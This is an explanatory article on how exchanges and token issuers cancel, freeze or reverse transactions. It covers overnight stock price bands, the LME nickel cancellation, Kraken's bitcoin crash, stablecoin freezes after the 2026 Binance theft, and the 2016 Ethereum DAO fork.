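The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Each stock's main exchange takes the closing price and the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., then sets limits 20% below the lower price and 20% above the higher one. A stock that closed at $40 and last sold for $42 in the evening can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. Reaching a limit doesn't automatically pause trading, but the main exchange can halt the stock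 for the rest of the night.

Nasdaq also plans to apply its clearly erroneous rules to overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). That seems to bring back the mismatch between price bands and cancellation thresholds that the 2022 change largely removed from daytime trading. If the usual outside-hours threshold applies, a sale at $35 just after one at $40 is within the overnight bands but far enough from the last price to be cancelled. The gap can be wider for low-priced stocks, because the limits for any stock that closes at $1 or more must be at least $3 from the reference price. A $5 stock can trade between $2 and $8, although the review threshold is only $1 either way.

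This may rarely matter. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges used trading on Blue Ocean, an existing overnight market, to estimate that the new bands would affect an average of one stock or fund a day. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders far from the market price, so its trades can't show how often people would try to place such orders. The exchanges plan to collect better data and, in 2027, introduce bands that move during the night.

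### The London Metal Exchange's cancelled nickel trades

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a whole morning's trading in nickel. Its rules let it cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, without the percentage threshold used in American rules.

Most of the trading was in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell nickel at a set price on a later date. Someone who has sold futures without owning the metal loses money when the price rises. The exchange's clearing house, which guarantees the trades, then demands cash, called margin, from the seller's broker to cover the loss. The broker in turn demands it from the seller.

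Tsingshan, a Chinese nickel and steel producer, had sold nickel in this way, reportedly more than 150,000 tonnes. Then Russia, a major nickel supplier, invaded Ukraine. The price rose from about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to about $48,000 at Monday's close. As it climbed, those who had sold nickel had to provide more margin or buy contracts to close their positions, and their buying raised the price further.

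Shortly after 6 a.m. London time on Tuesday, nickel passed $100,000. The LME suspended trading at 8:15, when the price had fallen back to around $80,000. Around midday it announced that it would cancel all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It didn't reopen the market until 16 March.

The LME gave two reasons. It thought the market had become disorderly, meaning that the price no longer had much to do with supply and demand for nickel, and it feared that its members couldn't pay their margin. If the price rose from $48,000 to $80,000 a tonne, a broker whose customers had sold 10,000 tonnes would have to find another $320 million, perhaps within hours. The LME's clearing house calculated that at Tuesday's prices, members together would owe nearly $20 billion in additional margin.

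The exchange expected several members to default. If a member that has sold nickel defaults, the clearing house has to close its positions by buying nickel while the price is already soaring. That can drive the price up further and bankrupt the next member. The clearing house covers any remaining loss partly from a fund that all its members pay into, so firms that had never traded nickel could have lost money too. Suspending trading would have stopped the price from rising, but members would still have owed the margin from Tuesday's trades. Cancelling those trades allowed the LME to go back to Monday's closing price.

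The cost fell on people who had sold nickel at Tuesday's prices. Elliott, an American hedge fund, claimed $456 million from the LME, and Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million. Neither had to break a rule to make its profit. A fund that sold 1,000 tonnes at $80,000 a tonne and later bought them back at $45,000 would have made $35 million. It would also have taken a risk, because it would have been down $40 million if nickel had risen to $120,000.

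Sellers like this help to end a price spike. If they expect an exchange to cancel their trades when the price gets too high, they have less reason to sell during a spike. The cancellation also helped Tsingshan and others that had made dangerously large bets against nickel, as well as the banks that had dealt with them. Other firms may conclude that a large enough losing position will get them rescued.

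The LME could have let the trades stand and collected margin at Monday's price. But the clearing house would then have guaranteed Elliott's profit without holding the cash to cover it. If the losing side had defaulted, other members might have had to pay Elliott. The LME was therefore partly choosing who should bear the loss, and it chose traders who could survive without the money.

Elliott and Jane Street challenged the decision in the High Court in London, which rejected both claims in November 2023. The judges accepted that the LME's rules gave it the power to cancel the trades, and that it had no duty to consult the traders who would lose out. The claimants also argued that the LME had taken their property, but their contracts had been subject to this power from the start. Elliott appealed without Jane Street and lost in October 2024. In this kind of case, English judges ask whether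 a decision was lawful and rational, so they did not decide whether cancelling the trades was the best option.

The LME had also helped to create the problem. Only fairly junior staff were on duty in the early hours of 8 March 2022, and the LME hadn't trained them to recognise a disorderly market. They switched off the price bands that were supposed to slow the rise. In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million (about $12 million) for these failures, the regulator's first fine for a British exchange. The fine didn't reinstate the cancelled trades, for which the two claimants had sought some $470 million in lost profits.

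### Kraken lets a 71% fall in bitcoin stand

In November 2026, Kraken, an American cryptocurrency exchange, refused to cancel trades made far below the market price. *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* (Cole, 2026) describes heavy selling in Kraken's Canadian-dollar markets that began on the evening of Friday 20 November, London time. The next morning, bitcoin fell there to 24,250 Canadian dollars (about US$16,900), roughly 71% below its price elsewhere.

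An analysis of Kraken's trading records found 122 trades within 15 minutes, totalling about 10.69 bitcoin, at prices below the equivalent of US$20,000 per bitcoin. Bitcoin was worth around $58,000 on other markets, so the sellers gave up more than $400,000 on those trades alone. Kraken said its systems had processed the orders correctly and it had found no sign of a breach. Nobody has established who or what caused the selling.

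The fall was larger than the 60% cutoff that American exchanges used after the flash crash. But the American rules might not have voided all these trades either, because the result depends on the reference price. The trades were far from bitcoin's price on other markets, but some may have looked normal compared with the last sale in Kraken's own Canadian-dollar market, where prices had been under pressure for about 12 hours.

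Kraken's *Exchange Trading Rules* make all completed trades "final and binding". Kraken has no automatic pause for large price moves, although it can suspend trading at its discretion. It rejects some orders when the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is too wide, and asks customers to confirm unusually large orders. These protections evidently didn't prevent the cheap sales.

Kraken also has less time than a stock exchange to cancel a trade. It settles trades immediately and lets customers withdraw their coins straight away, subject to limits. A buyer could have moved the cheap bitcoin to a private wallet before anyone at Kraken had looked at the price. If Kraken then cancelled the trade, it would have to recover the bitcoin from the buyer or pay the seller out of its own money.

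Other cryptocurrency exchanges have chosen differently. Gemini (2015) defended its power to void trades as common practice among regulated exchanges. It also promised new controls, including one that automatically cancels the rest of an order that has moved the price too far.

Like Elliott, the buyers on Kraken traded at an extraordinary price without deceiving anyone and made a profit that others resented. They kept theirs because Kraken treated the low price as the result of a working market, whereas the LME decided that its market had stopped working. Neither exchange accused the people who profited of fraud. If a thief had sold the bitcoin from a stolen account at the normal price, there would have been no pricing error to correct, and the owner would have needed someone to freeze the proceeds before the thief withdrew them.

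## Freezing stolen tokens through their issuers

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Within about 40 minutes of the main sweep, two companies had blocked roughly $1.8 billion of it, although the tokens were already at addresses that only the thieves controlled. The companies could do this without anyone's consent because they had issued the tokens and had built a power to block holders into the contracts that record them. A bank recalling a wire, by contrast, has to persuade the thief's bank to help.

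### How an issuer blocks an address

The two largest dollar stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. On Ethereum, each is a smart contract with a table of balances and a list of blocked addresses. Before the contract changes any balance, it checks the list and rejects the transfer if the sender is on it. A blocked thief still has the private key and can sign valid transactions, but he can't move the tokens.

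The issuer adds an address to the list by sending the contract a transaction signed with a special key. Validators process it like any other transaction and don't have to judge whether the tokens were stolen. Listing an address freezes its entire balance of the token. If a shopkeeper has 10,000 USDC and a customer pays him 100 stolen USDC, listing his address freezes all 10,100. The freeze applies to only one blockchain, so an issuer whose token exists on several has to repeat it on each.

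The contract can check the key but not whether a judge has approved the block, so the software cannot enforce the legal limits on this power. Circle's published policy is to block an address when the law requires it or when the address threatens the network's security. Tether's terms give it wider discretion, and it often blocks addresses at the request of the police.

Tether also requires several keyholders to approve a freeze, which protects its customers if a thief steals one key or an employee misuses one. But the approvals are public, so a holder who watches for them may move the tokens before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, a company that screens cryptocurrency transactions, estimated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million during such delays since 2017.

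### Freezing, destroying and reissuing tokens

Suppose a thief steals 100 USDT from a shopkeeper. Tether holds $100 in reserve to back them. If Tether blocks the thief's address, the 100 tokens still exist and the $100 stays in reserve.

Tether's contract also lets it destroy the tokens at a blocked address by setting the balance to zero. That alone would leave Tether with $100 that nobody could claim. To repay the shopkeeper, Tether has to create 100 new tokens and send them to him.

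Circle's standard contract has no command for erasing someone else's balance. If a thief steals 100 tokens, Circle can get much the same result by leaving them permanently blocked and creating 100 new ones for the victim. The blockchain then holds 200 tokens, but only 100 are usable.

Reissuing tokens is riskier for the issuer than freezing them. If Circle reissues $100 of frozen tokens to the wrong person and a court later orders it to unblock the old ones, it will owe $200 but hold only $100 in reserve. It therefore has good reason to wait until a court decides who owns the money. The issuer also earns money while it waits, because it normally keeps the interest on its reserves. A 3% return on the reserves behind $1 billion of frozen tokens would bring in $30 million a year.

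### Why bitcoin and ether have no such switch

Ether balances are part of the Ethereum network's own records, which no company runs. A simple transfer needs only a valid signature and enough ether to cover the amount and the fee. The software has no list of blocked addresses, and nobody has a special key that could add one. The same is true of bitcoin.

Validators can leave a thief's transfer out of the blocks they propose, but this delays it only briefly unless almost all of them join in. If validators with 90% of the deposited ether refuse the transfer and the rest accept it, the thief waits an average of ten 12-second turns, or two minutes. To stop him permanently, the majority would also have to reject any block that contained his transfer, which amounts to a new rule for the whole network.

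An exchange can freeze ether or bitcoin that a thief deposits there, because his balance is then an entry in the exchange's books. As long as he keeps the coins at his own address, nobody can freeze them this way.

### The first hours of the Binance theft

The thieves got in by deceiving employees and using malicious software and stolen credentials, according to Binance's incident report, as summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). They then set up permissions on the blockchain that let their own code move Binance's coins. Binance could suspend ordinary withdrawals, but these permissions kept working until it revoked them.

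The $6.36 billion figure comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, counted transfers on ten blockchains. The same coins were worth $6.23 billion at prices when TRM Labs published, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion. Chainalysis, another tracing company, first estimated $5.9 billion but gave $6.4 billion in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026).

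The two companies and the FBI attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied involvement.

Most of the money left Binance within about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Some was in bitcoin and ether, but billions of dollars were in stablecoins, and the thieves began exchanging those for ether before the issuers could act. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives TRM Labs' record of the main freezes:

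| Time (UTC) | Issuer | Tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Tether | 971.1 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle | 823 million USDC |
| 22:01 | Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 |

Tether first froze tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, though Chainalysis puts the start slightly later, by 21:14. By 00:30 UTC, Tether had frozen about 1.77 billion USDT. Including about $30 million that an emergency committee seized on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, the total came to roughly $2.7 billion.

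Ripple could freeze only part of what the thieves had taken from its products. It froze RLUSD, its dollar stablecoin, but had no way to freeze about $296 million worth of XRP (233 million tokens), the cryptocurrency closely associated with the company.

According to TRM Labs, the thieves still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, including more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. That leaves about $1.26 billion in other assets, such as XRP and stablecoins they had moved before a freeze.

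### How much did the issuers freeze?

Estimates of the frozen total run from $2.54 billion to about $3 billion. They come from different organisations at different times, and the later ones don't always measure the same thing:

| Date | Source of the count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 23:35 UTC | Binance | $2.54 billion | Frozen |
| 30 October, 00:30 UTC | TRM Labs | $2.7 billion | Frozen |
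| By 31 October | Chainalysis | About $2.8 billion | Frozen |
| 30 October | Binance | About $3 billion | Frozen |
| 12 November | US authorities | Over $2.7 billion | Frozen |
| 20 November | Elliptic | $2.85 billion | Frozen or seized |
| 23 November | US Department of Justice | Over $2.9 billion | Frozen, seized "and/or" returned |

The first three counts are from Novaknown. Binance's later figure is from the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), and the first American figure is from its *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The count by Elliptic, a third tracing company, is from Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

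Later freezes probably explain some of the increase, but they can't explain why the American authorities' figure on 12 November may have been lower than the one Binance gave two weeks earlier. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two. TRM Labs' $2.7 billion is the most useful figure for comparison because it has a precise time and a list of the freezes it includes.

### Why the Bybit thieves kept almost everything

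In February 2025 the same North Korean group stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, another exchange, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Almost all of it was ether or tokens closely tied to ether. Early efforts froze about $43 million.

The two rates are:

- Binance: $2.7 billion ÷ $6.36 billion = 42%
- Bybit: $43 million ÷ $1.46 billion = 3%

Using the lowest or highest early count would make the Binance rate 40% or 47%, so the choice of source hardly affects the comparison. The Bybit rate didn't improve much with time. That April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, put the frozen share at just under 4%.

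Novaknown attributes the difference to the kind of asset, not to a better response. A slow reaction doesn't seem to have been the main problem in 2025, which weakens the alternative explanation that the industry learned from Bybit and reacted faster in 2026. According to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025), the company labelled the stolen funds almost immediately. After 48 hours, the thieves had put at least $160 million through illicit channels, about 11% of the total. After five days, they had moved more than $400 million, or 27%. For days, investigators could see where most of the stolen ether was but couldn't stop it.

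The main exception at Bybit also supports Novaknown's explanation. The operators of mETH Protocol, which issues tokens backed by ether, recovered 15,000 of those tokens from the thieves. The tokens were worth roughly $43 million, so they probably account for most of the early total.

The Binance theft allows a better test, because the thieves took both kinds of asset on the same evening and the same companies responded. Issuers froze about $2.66 billion in stablecoins but missed at least another $730 million or so, of which the thieves sold about $373 million and put $360 million into lending platforms. About 78% of the stablecoins were therefore frozen, compared with about 1% of the ether and bitcoin, all of it in the seizure on Arbitrum. The 78% is probably a little too high, since the thieves may have disposed of other stablecoins that these figures miss.

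Speed still mattered, because issuers might have saved very little if they had responded the next morning. The thieves exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for ether in nearly 20 minutes. At that pace, they would have needed less than three hours to sell the $2.66 billion that issuers froze, though probably at much worse prices.

But even an instant freeze of every stablecoin would have stopped only about 53% of the Binance money. In the Bybit theft, it would have stopped close to the 3% that the response actually stopped. The mix of stolen assets therefore explains most of the gap between the two rates, though a fast response kept the Binance rate from being far lower than 42%.

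Lending platforms also limit what issuers can do. Once a thief deposits tokens on one, they go into a pool with other customers' money. The issuer can block the pool's address, but that would freeze everybody's deposits. However, *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that stablecoins can remain subject to freezes while they move through such platforms. An issuer may be able to freeze them when they are withdrawn.

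### What the thieves paid to escape a freeze

The thieves took a loss to get out of stablecoins. Chainalysis found that their $325 million bought ether worth $285 million, a loss of about 12%. Novaknown cites an estimate by Bitquery, a blockchain data company, that bad prices cost them about $119 million across all their trades. Most of that went to traders who exploited the price differences and to the operators who put the trades into blocks.

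A thief who expects an even chance of losing everything to a freeze should be willing to give up almost half of the tokens' value to avoid it, so a 12% loss is small. He lost so little partly because other people were ready to trade with him, and many of them may not have known where the tokens came from. If traders expected issuers to freeze stolen tokens even after a resale, they would probably demand a much larger discount, and honest sellers would then have to prove that their tokens weren't stolen.

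The thieves have since lost more because the price of ether fell. Their $325 million bought about 122,300 ether, which was worth about $215 million at the prices behind Elliptic's November figures. They would still have had $325 million if they had kept the stablecoins and avoided a freeze.

### What has happened to the money since

By 13 November, Binance had restored its customers' balances, replacing all the affected assets with its own money and two insurance funds. This may not have covered every loss. While deposits were suspended, some customers who had traded with borrowed money couldn't add funds to their accounts, and Binance's systems closed their positions.

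The amount returned to Binance is much less clear. On 30 October a spokesperson said the company had "begun recovering affected assets for users", according to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026). Three weeks later, Binance still hadn't given a figure. SomaXBT, an independent investigator, estimated $32 million, about 0.5% of the total, but that estimate refers to the money seized on Arbitrum. The committee described that money as still locked, so no return has been publicly confirmed.

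American prosecutors are trying to take ownership of the largest frozen sum. On 12 November, the Justice Department announced that it had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. On 23 November, it filed for forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times gives the amount as about $1.17 billion and notes that the complaint covers already frozen assets, so the sum doesn't add to the earlier totals.

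Stone (2026) reports in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* that the money is in USDC. If so, Circle must have frozen roughly $345 million more than TRM Labs had counted in the first hours.

Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if the government wins the forfeiture case, so the old tokens can stay where they are. The thieves still have the private keys, and prosecutors said that lifting Circle's block "would return control of the funds to the suspected hackers". No court had ruled on the forfeiture by 24 November.

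Meanwhile, the thieves have been moving the assets that no issuer can block. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that they had converted about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin by 7 November. Between 17 and 20 November they moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, mostly to new addresses. Stone, citing Elliptic, says at least $247 million has gone through services that hide the trail.

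In late November, Elliptic could still link about $2.35 billion to the thieves' addresses, including the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance, which hadn't moved since the theft. Elliptic had seen few signs that the thieves had turned the proceeds into cash. They may find the money hard to use, but nobody can take it from them without their keys.

### Mistaken freezes

An issuer can block an address in one transaction without first hearing from its owner. That speed made the Binance freezes possible, but it also means an innocent holder finds out only when a payment fails. The holder then has to prove where the money came from to a company that may have no contract with them, perhaps in another country.

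Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether in 2025 after Tether froze about $44.7 million in USDT at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that the police hadn't followed the proper legal procedure and that Tether shouldn't have acted on their request. Such requests leave an issuer with a difficult choice, because taking a week to check the paperwork would give a real thief time to move the tokens.

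Tracing can also connect innocent people with a crime. In August 2022, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that makes transfers harder to trace, somebody used it to send small amounts of ether to well-known people who hadn't asked for them. The lending platform Aave then blocked some of the recipients from its website because its screening tool had flagged their addresses. They could still move their tokens by other means, but an issuer relying on the same automatic test would have frozen the tokens themselves.

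### Political pressure

An issuer of dollar tokens can't easily defy the American government. It needs banks and usually keeps much of its reserve in US government debt. The government can also cut it off from American customers. Critics fear that a state could use a stablecoin's block list against dissidents or foreign rivals as easily as against thieves.

When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, Circle promptly blocked the listed addresses, which trapped about $75,000 in USDC. Tether did not block them, saying it would wait for instructions from law enforcement. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by listing the service's unalterable contracts, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. By then, anyone with lawful money at those addresses had been unable to use it for more than two years.

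Issuers may also have a stake in the cases they judge, as World Liberty Financial did in a dispute with Justin Sun, one of its largest investors. The company, which has close financial ties to President Trump's family, was among those that froze tokens after the Binance theft. In September 2025 it blocked an address belonging to Sun and holding about $100 million of another of its tokens. Sun called the freeze unreasonable. The company replied that it intervened only to protect users, and that most of the 272 addresses it had recently blocked were connected with phishing attacks.

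### Uneven use

Issuers differ widely in how much they freeze. AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether from 2023 to 2025 and $109 million frozen by Circle. Tether's total was roughly 30 times Circle's, although only two or three times as much USDT as USDC was in circulation. Circle's narrower freezing policy probably explains part of the difference, and criminals may also prefer USDT.

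Victims have complained that Circle's caution costs them money. In 2024 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, accused Circle of taking more than four months longer than other issuers to block funds linked to North Korean hackers. But after the Binance theft, Circle acted three minutes after Tether, "in coordination with law enforcement", so it can evidently move fast when the authorities are already involved.

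That probably favours large victims. Binance had tracing companies and American investigators working on its case within the hour, while a pensioner who loses $20,000 in USDC may wait days for the police to read her complaint.

### How the issuers defend the power

Circle defends its narrow policy by arguing that a private company shouldn't decide on its own who has committed a crime. Tether emphasises its cooperation with police around the world and how quickly stolen tokens disappear. Waiting for a legal order leads to fewer mistaken freezes than acting on suspicion, but lets more thieves escape.

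Both can also argue that dollar stablecoins were always subject to legal control. The reserves are in banks and government debt, which courts can freeze, and the issuer can refuse to redeem a thief's tokens even if its contract has no block list. But without the list, the thief could sell the tokens to someone else first, and the issuer would then have to either redeem stolen tokens or refuse to pay an honest buyer.

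American issuers will also no longer be able to give up the power to freeze tokens. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, requires them to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal, so a wrongly blocked holder can challenge it, though his money may be frozen in the meantime.

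## The 2016 Ethereum fork that returned The DAO's ether

In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund. Nobody can freeze ether at a thief's own address, but less than five weeks later, in July, most of the people running Ethereum's software installed a new version that returned the money to the fund's investors. It took about 12 million ether out of 116 accounts without needing the consent of whoever controlled them.

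Ethereum still relied on miners at the time, as Bitcoin does now, so miners had a large say in what happened.

### The DAO and its slow exit

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a venture capital fund with no managers. A company named Slock.it wrote its rules as smart contracts, which went live on 30 April 2016. Investors sent in ether and received tokens, at first 100 for each ether, that let them vote on which projects to fund. If enough of them voted and approved a project, the contract would pay it automatically. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) puts the amount raised at 12.7 million ether, worth about $150 million at the time. The fund held around 15% of all ether.

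An investor who disliked the fund's decisions couldn't withdraw her ether directly. She had to propose a "split", wait seven days and then move her share into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same code. The child DAO had its own opening period of 27 days. After that, sending the ether to an ordinary address required another proposal, which took about two weeks.

In May 2016, Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two other researchers publicly urged people to stop using The DAO. Sirer recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (2026) that this convoluted exit was the first thing to worry him. The exit later gave the investors time to get their money back.

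### How the attacker withdrew the same money many times

When an investor split from the fund, the contract paid out her ether before it recorded that she had used up her tokens. Sirer compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money and only then reduces the customer's balance.

Suppose the attacker has 100 tokens, which entitle him to 1 ether. He requests a split, and the contract starts to pay. On Ethereum, a payment can trigger a program the recipient wrote, and the attacker's program immediately requests the same split again. The contract checks his balance, which is still 100 tokens, and pays another ether. This can happen many times within one transaction, before the contract reaches the line that sets his tokens to zero.

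Swapping two lines of code would have prevented the attack. Slock.it had already included that fix in a planned version 1.1, but nobody could edit the contract that held the money. The security company WithSecure (2016) reports that Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, had written on 12 June that a bug of this kind in a similar project didn't put The DAO at risk.

The attack began five days later, on 17 June, and drained about $8 million an hour. It stopped after roughly six hours for reasons that remain unclear. By then, 3.6 million ether, worth about $53 million, had gone into a child DAO nicknamed the Dark DAO. The price of ether fell from about $20 to $15.

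The attacker now had to wait like any other investor who had split. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users that day that the attacker couldn't withdraw anything for about 27 days, until mid-July (Buterin 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). Junion adds the two weeks for a payment proposal and arrives at 41 days, or 28 July. The extra two weeks mattered because the fork didn't take effect until 20 July.

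### Doing nothing or stealing the money first

Ethereum itself had worked as designed, so its developers could have left The DAO's investors to bear the loss. The blog Hacking Distributed (2016), to which Sirer contributed, estimated that the investors would lose 30% to 100% of their investment. The range was wide because others could use the same flaw to take what the first attacker had left.

Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, and several other developers formed a group called Robin Hood to take the ether still in The DAO before anyone else did. On the day of the theft, they planned to join an existing split that was about to open, but Van de Sande lost his internet connection half an hour before the deadline. Four days later, new attackers began to drain the fund, and the group joined another split. Six million tokens donated by large investors let the group withdraw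 ether faster than its rivals, and it secured 7.2 million ether.

This kept most of the fund away from the copycats for the moment. But the money was now in another child DAO with the same flaw, and an attacker could follow it there. The move also did nothing about the 3.6 million ether in the Dark DAO.

### Why the attempt to block the attacker failed

On the day of the theft, Buterin also proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that a majority of miners can impose without everyone else updating their software. Miners would have refused any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have frozen the ether much as an issuer's block list freezes tokens, except that miners would have enforced it.

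*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced the software on 24 June and explained how miners could vote. Each Ethereum block has a limit on its computation, measured in "gas", which miners can raise or lower slightly. The freeze would begin if miners had lowered the limit from 4.7 million to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, about six days after the announcement. Miners who didn't update their software counted as voting against. A few approved accounts could still withdraw ether during the freeze and return it to its owners.

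If the freeze had held, the attacker's ether would have stayed trapped, and investors could have got back about 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in. The critic Paul Sztorc predicted that the attacker would bribe miners to stop enforcing the freeze, perhaps with a million ether. Buterin doubted that they would accept, because if one mining group included the attacker's transaction on its own, the majority would reject its blocks.

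On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to start, Sirer and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, published a more serious objection. A miner normally collects a fee for every computation, even when a transaction fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to throw out any transaction that touched the Dark DAO and would earn nothing for running it. An attacker could therefore write a program that did a million pointless calculations and then called the Dark DAO. The miner would do all the work before discovering that the transaction was forbidden. The attacker could also promise an enormous fee to get to the front of the queue, since he would never have to pay it.

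Miners couldn't easily screen out these programs. A program could hide the Dark DAO's address by computing it only while running, and no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. Limiting the size of transactions would have weakened the attack but not stopped it. Hacking Distributed predicted that blocks would be mostly empty during an attack. The attack wouldn't have stolen any more ether, but anyone betting on a fall in ether's price had a reason to try it.

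The Ethereum Foundation rated the danger as high. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) pointed out that no money could leave the affected funds before 14 July, so miners could vote down the freeze and wait for a better idea. The community dropped the freeze.

A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same problem would affect any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when they run. According to IBTimes' *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, Buterin and Sirer both came to see this as good news because a few large miners couldn't censor Ethereum by themselves. The problem also left a choice between doing nothing and a hard fork, which changes a blockchain's rules or balances and splits the chain if some participants refuse.

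### The edit at block 1,920,000

Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, published the Foundation's plan on 15 July, and Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, later wrote it up as a formal record. It worked like this:

1. At block 1,880,000, the developers fixed a list of 116 accounts. These were The DAO, its child DAOs and the side accounts where each kept certain extra payments from investors.
2. They put a new withdrawal contract on the blockchain. It could do little except give refunds.
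3. At the start of block 1,920,000, on 20 July, every computer running the new software moved all the ether in the listed accounts to the withdrawal contract. Nobody signed a transfer.
4. That block and the nine after it had to contain the words "dao-hard-fork", which helped computers tell the new chain from the old one.
5. Investors handed in their tokens to the withdrawal contract and received 1 ether for every 100.

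Handing in tokens took two transactions. DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract* told investors to first give the contract permission to take all the tokens in their account, then request the refund. If they gave permission for only some of the tokens, the request failed and they lost the fee.

The contract held more ether than it owed to token holders, because the price of tokens had risen during the sale. Late investors had paid up to 1.5 ether for 100 tokens. They got 1 ether back from the contract and had to claim the rest from The DAO's curators, who had helped oversee the fund.

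The contract calculated the surplus by adding its ether balance to the value of the tokens investors had already redeemed, then subtracting the value of all tokens. If it received 120 ether and all the tokens were worth 110, the surplus was 10. Once investors had redeemed tokens worth 30, it had 90 ether left, and 90 + 30 − 110 was still 10. The curators could therefore withdraw the surplus at any time without using ether meant for refunds. They withdrew 463,798 ether just 90 blocks after the fork.

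By the time Buterin announced the result that day, in Buterin (2016), *Hard Fork Completed*, investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether.

The refunds went to whoever held the tokens, who wasn't always the person who had suffered from the theft, because people had kept trading DAO tokens after the attack. Someone who panicked and sold cheaply in June got nothing from the fork, while the buyer collected a full refund. Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016) describes an alternative its author had suggested to the developers: refunding only the people who held tokens at a certain block. The developers chose the simpler method, which didn't require a list of those holders.

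That choice carried a risk because the withdrawal contract relied on the old DAO's record of who owned tokens, and the old DAO had already proved unreliable. A hacker who found a way to create fake tokens could have exchanged them for as much as $115 million in ether. Before the fork, Buterin sketched a proof that this was impossible, and the developers offered rewards for finding bugs. There is no sign that anyone exchanged fake tokens for ether.

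### Why 12 million ether moved when 3.6 million was stolen

By July, the fund's ether was spread across many accounts. About 3.6 million was in the Dark DAO, and 7.2 million was in the child DAO that the Robin Hood group had drained it into. The remaining 1.2 million or so presumably came from other accounts on the list.

Moving only the stolen ether would still have required a safe place to put it, because the original DAO and its child DAOs all had the flaw. The 7.2 million ether held by the Robin Hood group also belonged to investors, who would have had to wait for the group to withdraw and divide it. It was easier to collect all of The DAO's ether in one new contract and pay each token holder at the original price.

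A rollback on 20 July to the moment before the theft would have erased more than a month of everybody's transactions. A shopkeeper who had sold a bicycle for ether on 1 July would have lost both the bicycle and the payment. The fork left those transactions in place, although many people described it as a rollback and Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, wrote that it had rewritten the ledger.

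The fork left all those transactions in place, including the attacker's. Ethereum's developers call this kind of edit an irregular state change. The edit is still part of Ethereum's official specification, in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*. A computer that checks the chain's full history today processes the theft and then the edit made about 33 days later.

### How much support the fork had

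The Foundation didn't want to decide alone, so it used a website named Carbonvote, where people could cast one vote for each ether they held. The result would set the default in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that over 85% of the votes were for the fork, and Junion gives 87%.

Turnout was low, but exactly how low is hard to establish. Kathleen Breitman, an executive at the blockchain Tezos, wrote in Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* that "only a small percentage" of ether holders had voted. She added that voting closed in under 24 hours and was publicized only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. Breitman had a competing product to promote, but the short deadline alone makes a low turnout plausible. Because votes were weighted by wealth, 87% of the votes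 could also have come from a much smaller share of the voters.

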